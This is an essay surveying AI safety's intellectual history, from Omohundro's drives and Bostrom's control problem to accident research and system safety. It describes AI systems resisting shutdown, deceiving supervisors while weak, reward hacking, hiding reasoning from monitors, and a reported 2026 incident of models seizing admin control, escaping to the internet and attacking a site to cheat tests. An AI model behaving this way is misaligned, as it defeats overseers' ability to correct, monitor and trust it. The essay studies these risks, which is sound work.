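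The second premise comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 talk, which he published as a transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. Even without malice or a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It also has a reason to seek more computing power, which would improve its play, and to guard its goal, because if somebody changed the goal to checkers, its future self would neglect chess.

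How strong the reason is depends on how far ahead the goal reaches. Suppose the robot expects to win *N* more games if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. Resisting works with probability *s* and uses up effort worth *c* games. Resistance pays whenever

*sN* > *c*.

A robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible, with no end date, has an enormous *N*, so resistance is worthwhile even with a slim chance of success. If its goal covers only this afternoon's game, *N* is at most 1 and resistance will rarely be worthwhile.

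In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives" and claims that they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expects counteracting them to be hard. For example, a machine given an aversion to rewriting its own code might build a second machine to do the rewriting.

Omohundro bases his claim about "any design" partly on the argument that agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel from city to city and end up where they started. A self-improving machine would notice such flaws and remove them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. Bostrom doubts this, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping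 them and saves the effort of fixing them. He makes only the weaker claim, which is easier to defend, that "many" intelligent agents will pursue the same intermediate goals. He adds that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they have equally powerful competitors or lack technology that makes resources easy to gather.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) raises the more basic objection that a chess program only searches through board positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. It cannot plan to protect its power supply, because a power supply is not a chess position. This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its own off switch, and an AI agent that writes software and manages servers might have one too.

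For the third premise, Yampolskiy imagines that people order a superintelligence to make everyone happy. It could give them all drugs, operate on their faces to fix them in a smile, or kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) do the same with moral theories in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. A machine told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill all humans. One told to satisfy people's desires might alter their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, because that would be easier than building a world that suits everyone.

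A small error in specifying a machine's goals can do disproportionate damage. Suppose people care about ten things that all compete for the same resources, and a designer specifies nine correctly but leaves out the tenth. A perfect optimiser would give the tenth no resources. If the tenth is human freedom or oxygen, getting the other nine does not make up for losing it. The damage is milder if pursuing the other nine also happens to provide the tenth, or if the machine has a reason to stop optimising early.

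These examples are partly dated because they depend on a machine that takes instructions literally. Yampolskiy named his "paradox" after the fear that superintelligent machines would be "too dumb to possess commonsense", but current language models can easily recognize that an order to make people happy is not a request for surgery. The argument still holds because Yampolskiy and Fox had already distinguished understanding from motivation. A machine that passes the Moral Turing Test can predict people's moral answers, but it need not act on them. This distinction weakens the third premise, however. If a machine already understands what people value, designers do not have to write it all down, though they still have to motivate the machine to act on it.

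### Friendly AI and Bostrom's control problem

Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI". Yampolskiy and Fox use the term for a machine whose primary goal is human welfare, "correctly defined". Since nobody has the correct definition, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work it out by studying people. The AI would then pursue what he called their coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those extrapolated wishes agree. He did not show that people's extrapolated wishes would agree on much. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the idea, thought it more feasible to give machines general qualities such as compassion than a specific friendliness to humans.

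Yampolskiy himself soon lost faith in the remedy. In the later interview with MIRI, he called every step toward Friendly AI "simply impossible". Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI might be impossible, because nothing proves it can exist in the way that humans prove general intelligence can.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the control problem its standard form and treated shared goals as one of several possible remedies. He compared the problem with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hires an agent and has to make sure that the agent carries out the principal's wishes. Here the developer is the principal and the AI is the agent. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, points out that the problem falls on the engineers who build the superintelligence's precursor, because by the time the superintelligence exists, it may be too late to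 start.

Bostrom thinks developers cannot rely on watching a machine for a few months, as an employer might watch a new employee, because a machine with bad goals would have a strong reason to behave well while it was weak. He divides the remaining remedies into two groups.

Capability control limits what the system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists its main forms. Developers can confine the system, reward it for cooperating, or "stunt" it by restricting its abilities or information. They can also set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses a boundary. Each method has a drawback. For example, a system stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth building. According to the guide, these methods may only help temporarily, since a less careful developer can overtake a careful one, but a contained AI might do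 enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation.

Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Designers can specify goals or rules directly, give the system modest ambitions, or give it a procedure for discovering the right values, as Yudkowsky proposed. They can also start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a copy of a human one, and make it more intelligent. Bostrom regards capability control as temporary at best, so his approach ultimately depends on motivation selection.

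### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, blames the danger on the way his own field defines intelligence. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that this is a reasonable account of human intelligence, because humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that machines should pursue our objectives, which we can seldom state completely. He gives the example of a social media algorithm that has to maximise clicks, which can learn to change its users so that they click more predictably.

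Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell and his colleagues express this as an "assistance game" between a person who knows what they want and a robot that does not know but has to help them get it.

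The most important result is that a robot can have reason to let its owner switch it off when the owner knows something it does not. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. It can go ahead, which is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, or it can ask the owner, who switches it off if the plan is bad. If the owner always judges correctly, asking is worth 10*p*, because the bad outcome never happens. At *p* = 0.6, going ahead is worth 2 and asking is worth 6, so the robot asks and lets the owner decide.

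But owners make mistakes. If the owner misjudges the plan with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad, then asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*). This beats going ahead only if

*e* < 1 − *p*,

so the robot defers only while it is more likely to be wrong about the plan than its owner is to misjudge it. With an owner who errs one time in ten, a robot that is 60 percent sure will ask and one that is 95 percent sure will not. A robot that is right to be so sure does its owner a favour by going ahead. If it has become sure of the wrong thing, it will override the correction it most needs.

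The safety of Russell's scheme therefore depends on the machine remaining uncertain for as long as it might be mistaken. Russell himself notes that the guarantee that the robot will do its owner no harm on average holds only under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. He also stresses that uncertainty helps only if more evidence can arrive, because a machine that expects to learn nothing further will maximise the average of its guesses. Two other problems remain open: how a machine that serves many people should weigh their preferences against each other, and how to keep a machine from changing people's preferences if that is easier than satisfying them.

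### Law, services and the problem of evidence

Hanson's objection holds up better against Yampolskiy and Fox's reply than they suggest. He thinks people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, without first checking that they share the same values. Yampolskiy quotes Hanson's conclusion that robots "well-integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us". In their reply, Yampolskiy and Fox assume a single intelligence more powerful than the entire state, whereas Hanson expects a large population of robots that need law to deal with each other.

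Which of them is right depends largely on how suddenly machines improve. If one system's redesigns bring ever larger gains, as in Good's intelligence explosion, it may leave every rival behind and not need the law. If many systems improve together, each has to take the others into account, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how this would change their incentives. Even a balance of power would not protect people if the machines wrote their law to exclude humans from its protection.

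The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether AI should be thought of as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that companies develop AI as services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Automating AI research would speed up progress, but the improvement would come from many separate services and the people who direct them. No single system would have to rewrite itself or have long-term goals of its own. People could then use superhuman abilities without creating a superhuman agent.

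Bostrom had anticipated part of this by arguing that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent told to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever to check that it had made exactly 32. But he says this holds only if further checking has no downside for the agent, a condition that supports Drexler. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 percent doubt, each check halves it, and the agent treats each check as being as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of failure. The agent stops after 13 checks. Budgets and deadlines, which any commercial service has, therefore do much to contain such an agent, provided its goal includes respecting them.

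The better reply to Drexler is that customers will pay more for a system that runs a project than for one that answers questions about it. Such a system has to plan ahead, obtain what it needs and work around obstacles. Drexler argued that people did not have to build agents like this, but he did not deny that they could, so the danger remains if they build them anyway.

Other critics doubt that the premises can be tested. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, finds it "very difficult to imagine" how AIs would lock people out. He considers the matter an engineering problem. If people dislike an AI's decisions, he argues, they will change the algorithm, as they always have. The science writer Brian Clegg thinks Bostrom gave too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

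Believers reply that all this experience comes from machines too weak to resist. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test. If a dangerous machine would behave well until it was strong, then good behaviour today is little evidence of safety, and no observation of a weak machine's behaviour could refute the theory. The orthogonality thesis is even harder to test, since no experiment can refute a claim about what is possible in principle. The second premise is easier to test because it predicts that agents with long-term goals will tend to resist shutdown and modification when they can. Researchers have begun to look for this in systems that are not yet dangerous. A negative result would not prove a superintelligence safe, but repeated negative results from increasingly capable agents should make anyone less confident in the argument.

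### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the older argument, the danger was that programmers would write down the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers no longer write goals down. Developers instead train a system until it performs well, and it may acquire aims that served it in training but differ from what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food; humans then invented sweeteners without calories. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

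Training makes the third premise harder to dismiss, because developers cannot read a trained system's goals in its code. It makes the second premise less certain, because Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future machine with an explicit goal that it would protect, and expressly set aside systems that learn from rewards. The leading laboratories now use reward-based training to produce their agents. Finding out whether this creates stable long-term goals requires studying the training itself, because the 2012 argument does not cover it.

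Those laboratories train goal-directed agents and use AI for much of their own research. Drexler was right that AI could accelerate AI research without a single program rewriting itself, since many systems and people share the work. He was too hopeful that agents could be avoided, because companies have built them for their usefulness. Holders of the view worry about this combination because agents with slightly wrong goals could pass them on to the next generation they help to build.

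Some of them have also returned to the idea of prohibition. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell signed it. The proposed ban is similar to the one Yampolskiy called for in 2011 and softened a year later, but it applies only to superintelligence and not to other AGI research.

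## The view that the central problem is accidents in machine learning

Between 2015 and 2018, machine-learning researchers made accidents the new central problem of AI safety. On this view, an accident is unintended harm that a system causes because people gave it the wrong objective or trained it carelessly. The harm can be as small as a broken vase, and researchers can study it in existing systems without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

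### The open letter and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2015 that was much milder than its call for a ban on superintelligence ten years later. Galef (2015) announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as the letter is titled, calls for research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. The signatories included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Yampolskiy, as well as Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, and the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind.

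In a longer document with the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research in four areas: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against outsiders, and control over a system that turns out to be wrong. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up. This behavior meets the specification, so a proof that the robot does what was specified would not reveal the mistake.

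In the long-term half of the document, Russell and colleagues recommend research on two of Yampolskiy's subjects: containers for dangerous systems, for which they cite him, and the verification of systems that modify themselves many times in succession. They also report that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to his grand challenge, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot be used in any straightforward way to verify another system like itself without becoming inconsistent.

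Elon Musk responded to the letter by pledging $10 million. On 1 July 2015, the institute selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The charitable funder Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. One project, at MIRI, was about superintelligent systems, but others were about AI that explains its decisions, human control of weapons and the economics of automation. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, won a grant to study how a learning system can notice that it is failing to cope with a new situation. Computer scientists could now get money for AI safety research without taking a position on the intelligence explosion.

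### What counts as an accident

The grants also supported Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, who with five colleagues at Google Brain, Stanford and OpenAI wrote the list of problems that came to define this view. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design a real AI system badly. Because the definition covers only unintended harm, it excludes a burglar using AI to pick targets or a company making its app addictive on purpose.

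Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from superintelligence made the discussion needlessly speculative, though they did not dismiss the fear of it. They expected the same basic problems to cause small accidents now and perhaps large ones later, and most of the case for their approach rests on this expectation. If it is right, researchers can practise on harmless failures. But practice on weak systems is less useful if, as Bostrom feared, a system strong enough to deceive its supervisors fails in ways that weaker systems never do.

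They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrate each problem with a robot that cleans an office.

### The wrong objective

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, it will knock over the vase to save even a moment, which is called a negative side effect. The designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many such objects for anyone to list.

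A more general remedy is to penalise change. The robot's score becomes its reward for the task minus λ*d*, where *d* measures how far the room differs from its original state and λ sets how heavily differences are penalised. But such a robot would also resist changes that people make, such as moving a chair. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot is holding a heavy box. The value of *d* also depends on how the robot represents the room, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

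Another remedy for side effects is to penalise an agent's influence over its surroundings, which researchers can measure by how much information its actions carry about what happens next. On that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot penalised this way might even smash the vase to remove its ability to break it later. Amodei and colleagues still hoped for a general solution, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing, and what one learns about side effects might transfer to the other.

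In reward hacking, the robot gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If they notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The last case illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

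The problem is hard to remove because designers can reward only what a sensor or program reports about the office, not its actual cleanliness, and a capable agent may find a way to change the report. Capping the reward removes the incentive to seek enormous scores, but a robot can still reach a modest cap by not looking at the mess. Amodei and colleagues also suggest deliberately planting a weakness and watching whether the agent exploits it.

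### An objective that is too costly to check

Sometimes the designers know what they want, but checking for it often is impractical. The cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. It could ask the office workers each evening whether they have lost anything, but they would soon tire of answering. The problem of scalable oversight is how to get good behaviour from a few careful checks and many quick ones.

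A few checks can be enough if they are thorough. Suppose that hiding a mess under the rug saves the robot effort worth 1 point, that inspectors lift the rug on a fraction *f* of evenings, and that they deduct 30 points if they find something. The robot then loses 30*f* points on average by hiding the mess, so it does better by cleaning properly whenever *f* is above 1/30, or about one evening a month. This assumes that inspectors who look will find the mess, which is reasonable for a rug but much less so for a long computer program, where an expert may miss a fault after hours of reading.

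### Harm from learning

Even with the right objective, a robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. In a common training method, the agent acts at random a small part of the time. If it does so on 1 percent of its steps, and one random action in 1,000 is disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 steps is about 63 percent. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules work only for dangers they have thought of. More generally, Amodei and colleagues suggest practice in simulation, or in places where the agent can recover from any mistake, such as high above the ground for a helicopter.

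The remaining problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Worse, it may be just as confident as before. If engineers know how the new conditions differ, they can correct for this in advance. For example, a speech program might get 2 percent of words wrong in clean recordings and 20 percent wrong in noisy ones. Its error rate would be 3.8 percent on a test set with 10 percent noisy recordings. To estimate the rate for a customer with 50 percent noisy recordings, the engineers would count each noisy recording five times (0.5/0.1) and each clean one 0.56 times (0.5/0.9), which gives 11 percent.

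The method generally weights each input *x* by *p\**(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. It fails for kinds of input that never occurred in training. It also assumes that the correct output for a given input is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption, so the system may fail without anyone noticing.

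### What the new definition gained and lost

The main benefit of this view was that researchers could run experiments. To study side effects, Amodei and colleagues proposed a toy world full of vases, rearranged for every trial so that the agent has to learn to avoid damage in general. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built a set of toy worlds called *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In each one, the agent sees a reward but not the performance score that the researchers also keep. The researchers class a problem as one of specification if the two differ, since an agent can then collect its full reward while behaving badly, and they class any failure as a robustness problem if the two are the same. They also included problems about supervision, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Neither of the two standard learning agents they tested solved the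 problems satisfactorily.

Results of this kind could appear at ordinary machine-learning conferences, where philosophical arguments about superintelligence rarely appeared. But this approach dropped or narrowed most of the questions Yampolskiy had asked in 2011.

| Question in 2011 | What became of it in the 2016 list |
|---|---|
| How can people confine a dangerous AI? | Reduced to one suggestion, a sandbox that keeps an agent away from its own reward signal |
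| Which questions are safe to ask it? | Dropped |
| How can safety survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement? | Dropped |
| Can each version come with a proof of safety? | Kept only for parts of a system, because formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning |
| What should machines have instead of ethics? | Kept in a new form: an objective that captures what the designer meant |
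| Which decisions must people keep? | Kept in part: the agent may have to ask a person before a risky action |
| Should governments restrict AGI research? | Dropped |
| Should robots have rights? | Dropped |

Amodei and colleagues name privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy as related problems and call research on them urgent, but deliberately leave it to others. They say almost nothing about the companies that build and sell AI. The narrow scope kept the list short enough to work on, but a reader who took it to cover the whole field would conclude that safety depends only on designers and their machines.

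### How later lists widened it

Researchers soon brought back much of what the 2016 list had excluded. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at the ICLR conference, adopts a scheme that DeepMind researchers published in 2018. The scheme has three parts: specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use). Assurance is the main addition, and it includes finding out whether a system works as intended without a formal account of what it should do. The workshop's organisers also counted fairness and privacy as safety problems. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings but leaves out how to train operators and how to fit AI into existing networks.

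Hendrycks's *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes detecting malicious use, and systemic safety concerns hazards in the setting where people use a system, such as poor computer security. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this a wider view of safety than that of Amodei and colleagues, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reuses the four headings. The Singapore Consensus, which an international group of researchers agreed on in 2025, arranges research by stage: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. It adds research on making society more resilient when those efforts fail.

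Self-improvement was the last topic to return, this time as something to test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools, and agents that copy themselves. These tests don't provide the guarantee over thousands of generations that Yampolskiy wanted, but they let researchers look for early signs of the problem in existing systems, as Amodei and colleagues had done with accidents.

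### Did the list describe real accidents?

Amodei and colleagues based their categories largely on research papers and imagined examples. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found that the technical label usually left out an important part of what went wrong.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using public roads to develop its software, so this looks like unsafe exploration. The software did not identify the pedestrian, and the operator who should have stepped in was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to supervise its operators, since managers could review their behaviour afterwards, but managers "rarely did so". Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

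A Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in 2016, when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. He could have overridden the system at any time, an ability that researchers on safe interruption want people to have, but he had come to rely on it and was not ready to act.

The example for scalable oversight is a Texas cancer centre that spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer treatment guidelines. Four cases would not be enough to change Watson's recommendations.

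The example of side effects fits the 2016 definition worst. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Netflix chose to release the data, so the harm came from the company's priorities, not from an agent knocking something over. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should derive their categories from real cases, pay attention to mistakes in everyday engineering, and let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*.

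Much of this is compatible with what Amodei and colleagues wrote. They say that solutions to side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each product might fail. They abstracted from particular cases because they believed wrong objectives have general causes, such as goals that a sensor can only partly observe, so a remedy for one case might work in others. Abstraction also lets researchers work on faults before they cause accidents, whereas case studies are limited to accidents that have already happened. In 2016 reward hacking was mostly a curiosity of simulations and video games. Ten years later it is a common fault in commercial products, and researchers had named it and listed possible remedies before it became common.

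Raji and Dobbe are still right that the list does not help predict whether a safeguard will work at a particular company. Uber, for example, had a safeguard, but nobody used it enough.

### Reward hacking in 2026

An incident in July 2026 supports both sides of this dispute. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to take administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, then patched the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate, got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. This behaviour is reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues described it, though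 on a far larger scale than their example of a robot that closes its eyes. The two months of unnoticed activity are closer to the failure at Uber.

Modern models often cheat even though they can tell that people do not want them to. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, describes models that disavow cheating when asked and then do it. Rogero reproduces a METR test in which a model cheated in 80 percent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended, the model cheated in 95 percent of runs. This fits the distinction, also made in the argument about superintelligence, between understanding what people want and being motivated to do it.

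Training is a likely source of the cheating, because successful cheating raises a model's score and training strengthens whatever raises the score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. According to Rogero, the paper found more cheating in models with more reinforcement learning, and 72 percent of the cheating episodes included explicit reasoning, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

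Small failures of this kind can also lead to larger ones. Rogero reports an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. This is good evidence for the expectation behind Amodei and colleagues' approach. A partial remedy is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions. Nobody fully understands why this works, and it has known gaps. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but if they penalise those signs, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and cheat anyway.

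The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results for other models from the same tests: 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

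Even the lowest of these rates may be too high for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent has 100 opportunities a day and a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each, independently of the others, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once that day.

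The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent with Gray Swan but 11 percent on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. One reason may be that testers define cheating differently. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a side effect, like knocking over the vase. Measured rates also depend on how much cheating is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to search its test records for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases.

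More capable models do not always cheat more. They generally did in two comparisons Rogero cites, though one company's models were an exception in each, and they cheated less in a third. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its software tasks, yet by December an OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably when they try. It is less clear how far low rates in tests carry over to real work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed planting deliberate weaknesses, which Gray Swan's scenarios resemble, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise such a trap, avoid it and do harm in less obvious ways.

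## The view that AI safety is a branch of system safety

Engineers who work in system safety treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. To them, a model is one component, so scores for models, such as Gray Swan's cheating rates, cannot show that the system around a model is safe. They see AI as the latest kind of software to enter aircraft, hospitals and offices, and AI safety as the branch of system safety that deals with it. On this view, the field is more than twenty years older than the name Yampolskiy gave it.

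### Expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s

In the late 1980s, NASA had a prototype program for diagnosing faults in aircraft and paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to examine how to establish that such software was trustworthy. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) focused mainly on expert systems built on specialists' rules.

Rushby had several reasons to distrust these programs. Programmers built them by trial and error, adding a rule whenever a case went wrong. Specialists often could not explain how they really reached their judgements. A tiny change in the input could make the program follow a different path and give a different answer. The most serious problem was that there was usually no specification, so users could not recognise a failure. A wrong diagnosis might be discovered only at an autopsy, or when mechanics took the engine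 apart. Rushby quotes two other engineers who described a circle in which nobody required checks on expert systems because nobody knew how to do them, and nobody knew how because nobody had done them.

At a workshop that August, Rushby had argued that for many systems the important question is "how badly can it fail?" rather than "how well does it work?", because some failures do far more harm than normal operation does good (Rushby 1988, in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*). The NASA report bases a method on this question. Engineers should write down both the desired competency, which is how well the system ought to perform, and the minimum competency, which is how badly it may perform. The desired competency is often vague ("as good as a factory expert"), but engineers can often make the minimum precise.

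Rushby's example is a program that plans how to load army vehicles onto a transport aircraft that will drop them by parachute. Nobody can easily tell whether a plan is the best possible, but a second, simple program can check that the aircraft stays balanced at every stage of the drop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and carries three 10-tonne vehicles, one at its balance point, one 4 metres in front and one 4 metres behind. It is perfectly balanced on take-off. Once the rear vehicle has gone, the centre of gravity moves forward by

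(10 × 4) / (40 + 10 + 10) ≈ 0.67 metres.

If the limit is half a metre, the checker rejects the plan. The check does not depend on how the planner produced the plan, however sophisticated or erratic the planner is.

Rushby also thought that software with the strictest requirements should behave least like AI, and that engineers should sometimes do without AI altogether. He cites a study of seven forecasters who judged the severity of hailstorms from radar images. The researchers fitted a simple weighted formula to each forecaster's judgements, and on 75 storms six of the seven formulas beat an expert system built for the job. The expert system beat all seven formulas on a larger set of 453 cases, but the formulas cost a tiny fraction as much.

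In *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1988) considered it inevitable that people would sue over losses caused by an expert system's advice. They wanted developers and buyers to settle their responsibilities beforehand. They also recommended the standard techniques of preliminary hazard analysis, which looks for dangers early in a design, and failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail and what would follow. They listed design defects separately from manufacturing defects, a distinction missing from Yampolskiy's later comparison with product liability.

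In medicine, the main advocate was John Fox, the psychologist who co-wrote *Safe and Sound*. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) reported growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. A British report had called in 1989 for restrictions on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. Fox wanted programs to be able to show a skilled supervisor their options, data, assumptions and goals, and he wanted the supervisor to be able to overrule them where practical. In the early 1990s he set up the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project to design agents as trustworthy as a competent person. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson later added explicit hazard management during operation to a list of approaches to safety that also includes rigorous software engineering, quality control of the medical content and full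 documentation.

Companies used the technology and mostly ignored the safety work. Fox had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment must. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), he called this assumption naive and said that among commercial suppliers "safety always takes a back seat". He expected AI to need regulation like the drug industry's.

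By then the subject had a substantial literature. O'Keefe and O'Leary's *Expert system verification and validation* (1993) is a 40-page survey and tutorial on checking such programs. Robertson's *Guest Editorial* (1997) introduced a journal issue on their safety, including a paper on how to argue statistically that a neural network is safe. Robertson observed that whether a system creates a safety problem depends on the context in which people use it.

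Neither the 2011 paper that founded AI safety engineering, which has 49 references, nor its 2012 revision cites Rushby, Hyman or John Fox. (The revision's co-author, Joshua Fox, is a different person.) The earlier "concrete work" that Yampolskiy credits is by Diana Gordon-Spears, who from 1998 studied how to assure the behaviour of agents that adapt. He later turned to an established discipline, computer security, for help. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collects reported AI failures and proposes borrowing ideas from cybersecurity experts.

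The omission is understandable, since an expert system could not redesign itself or persuade people to let it out of a laboratory. But it left a gap, because Yampolskiy asked for proofs of safety without defining "safe", and a minimum competency requirement is the kind of statement such a proof needs.

### Accidents as failures of control

Most people who now apply system safety to AI rely on the theory of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson studies accidents by asking who or what should have kept the system out of a dangerous state, and why that control was inadequate. The controller may be a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Traditional investigators instead trace a chain of events back to a broken part or a careless operator.

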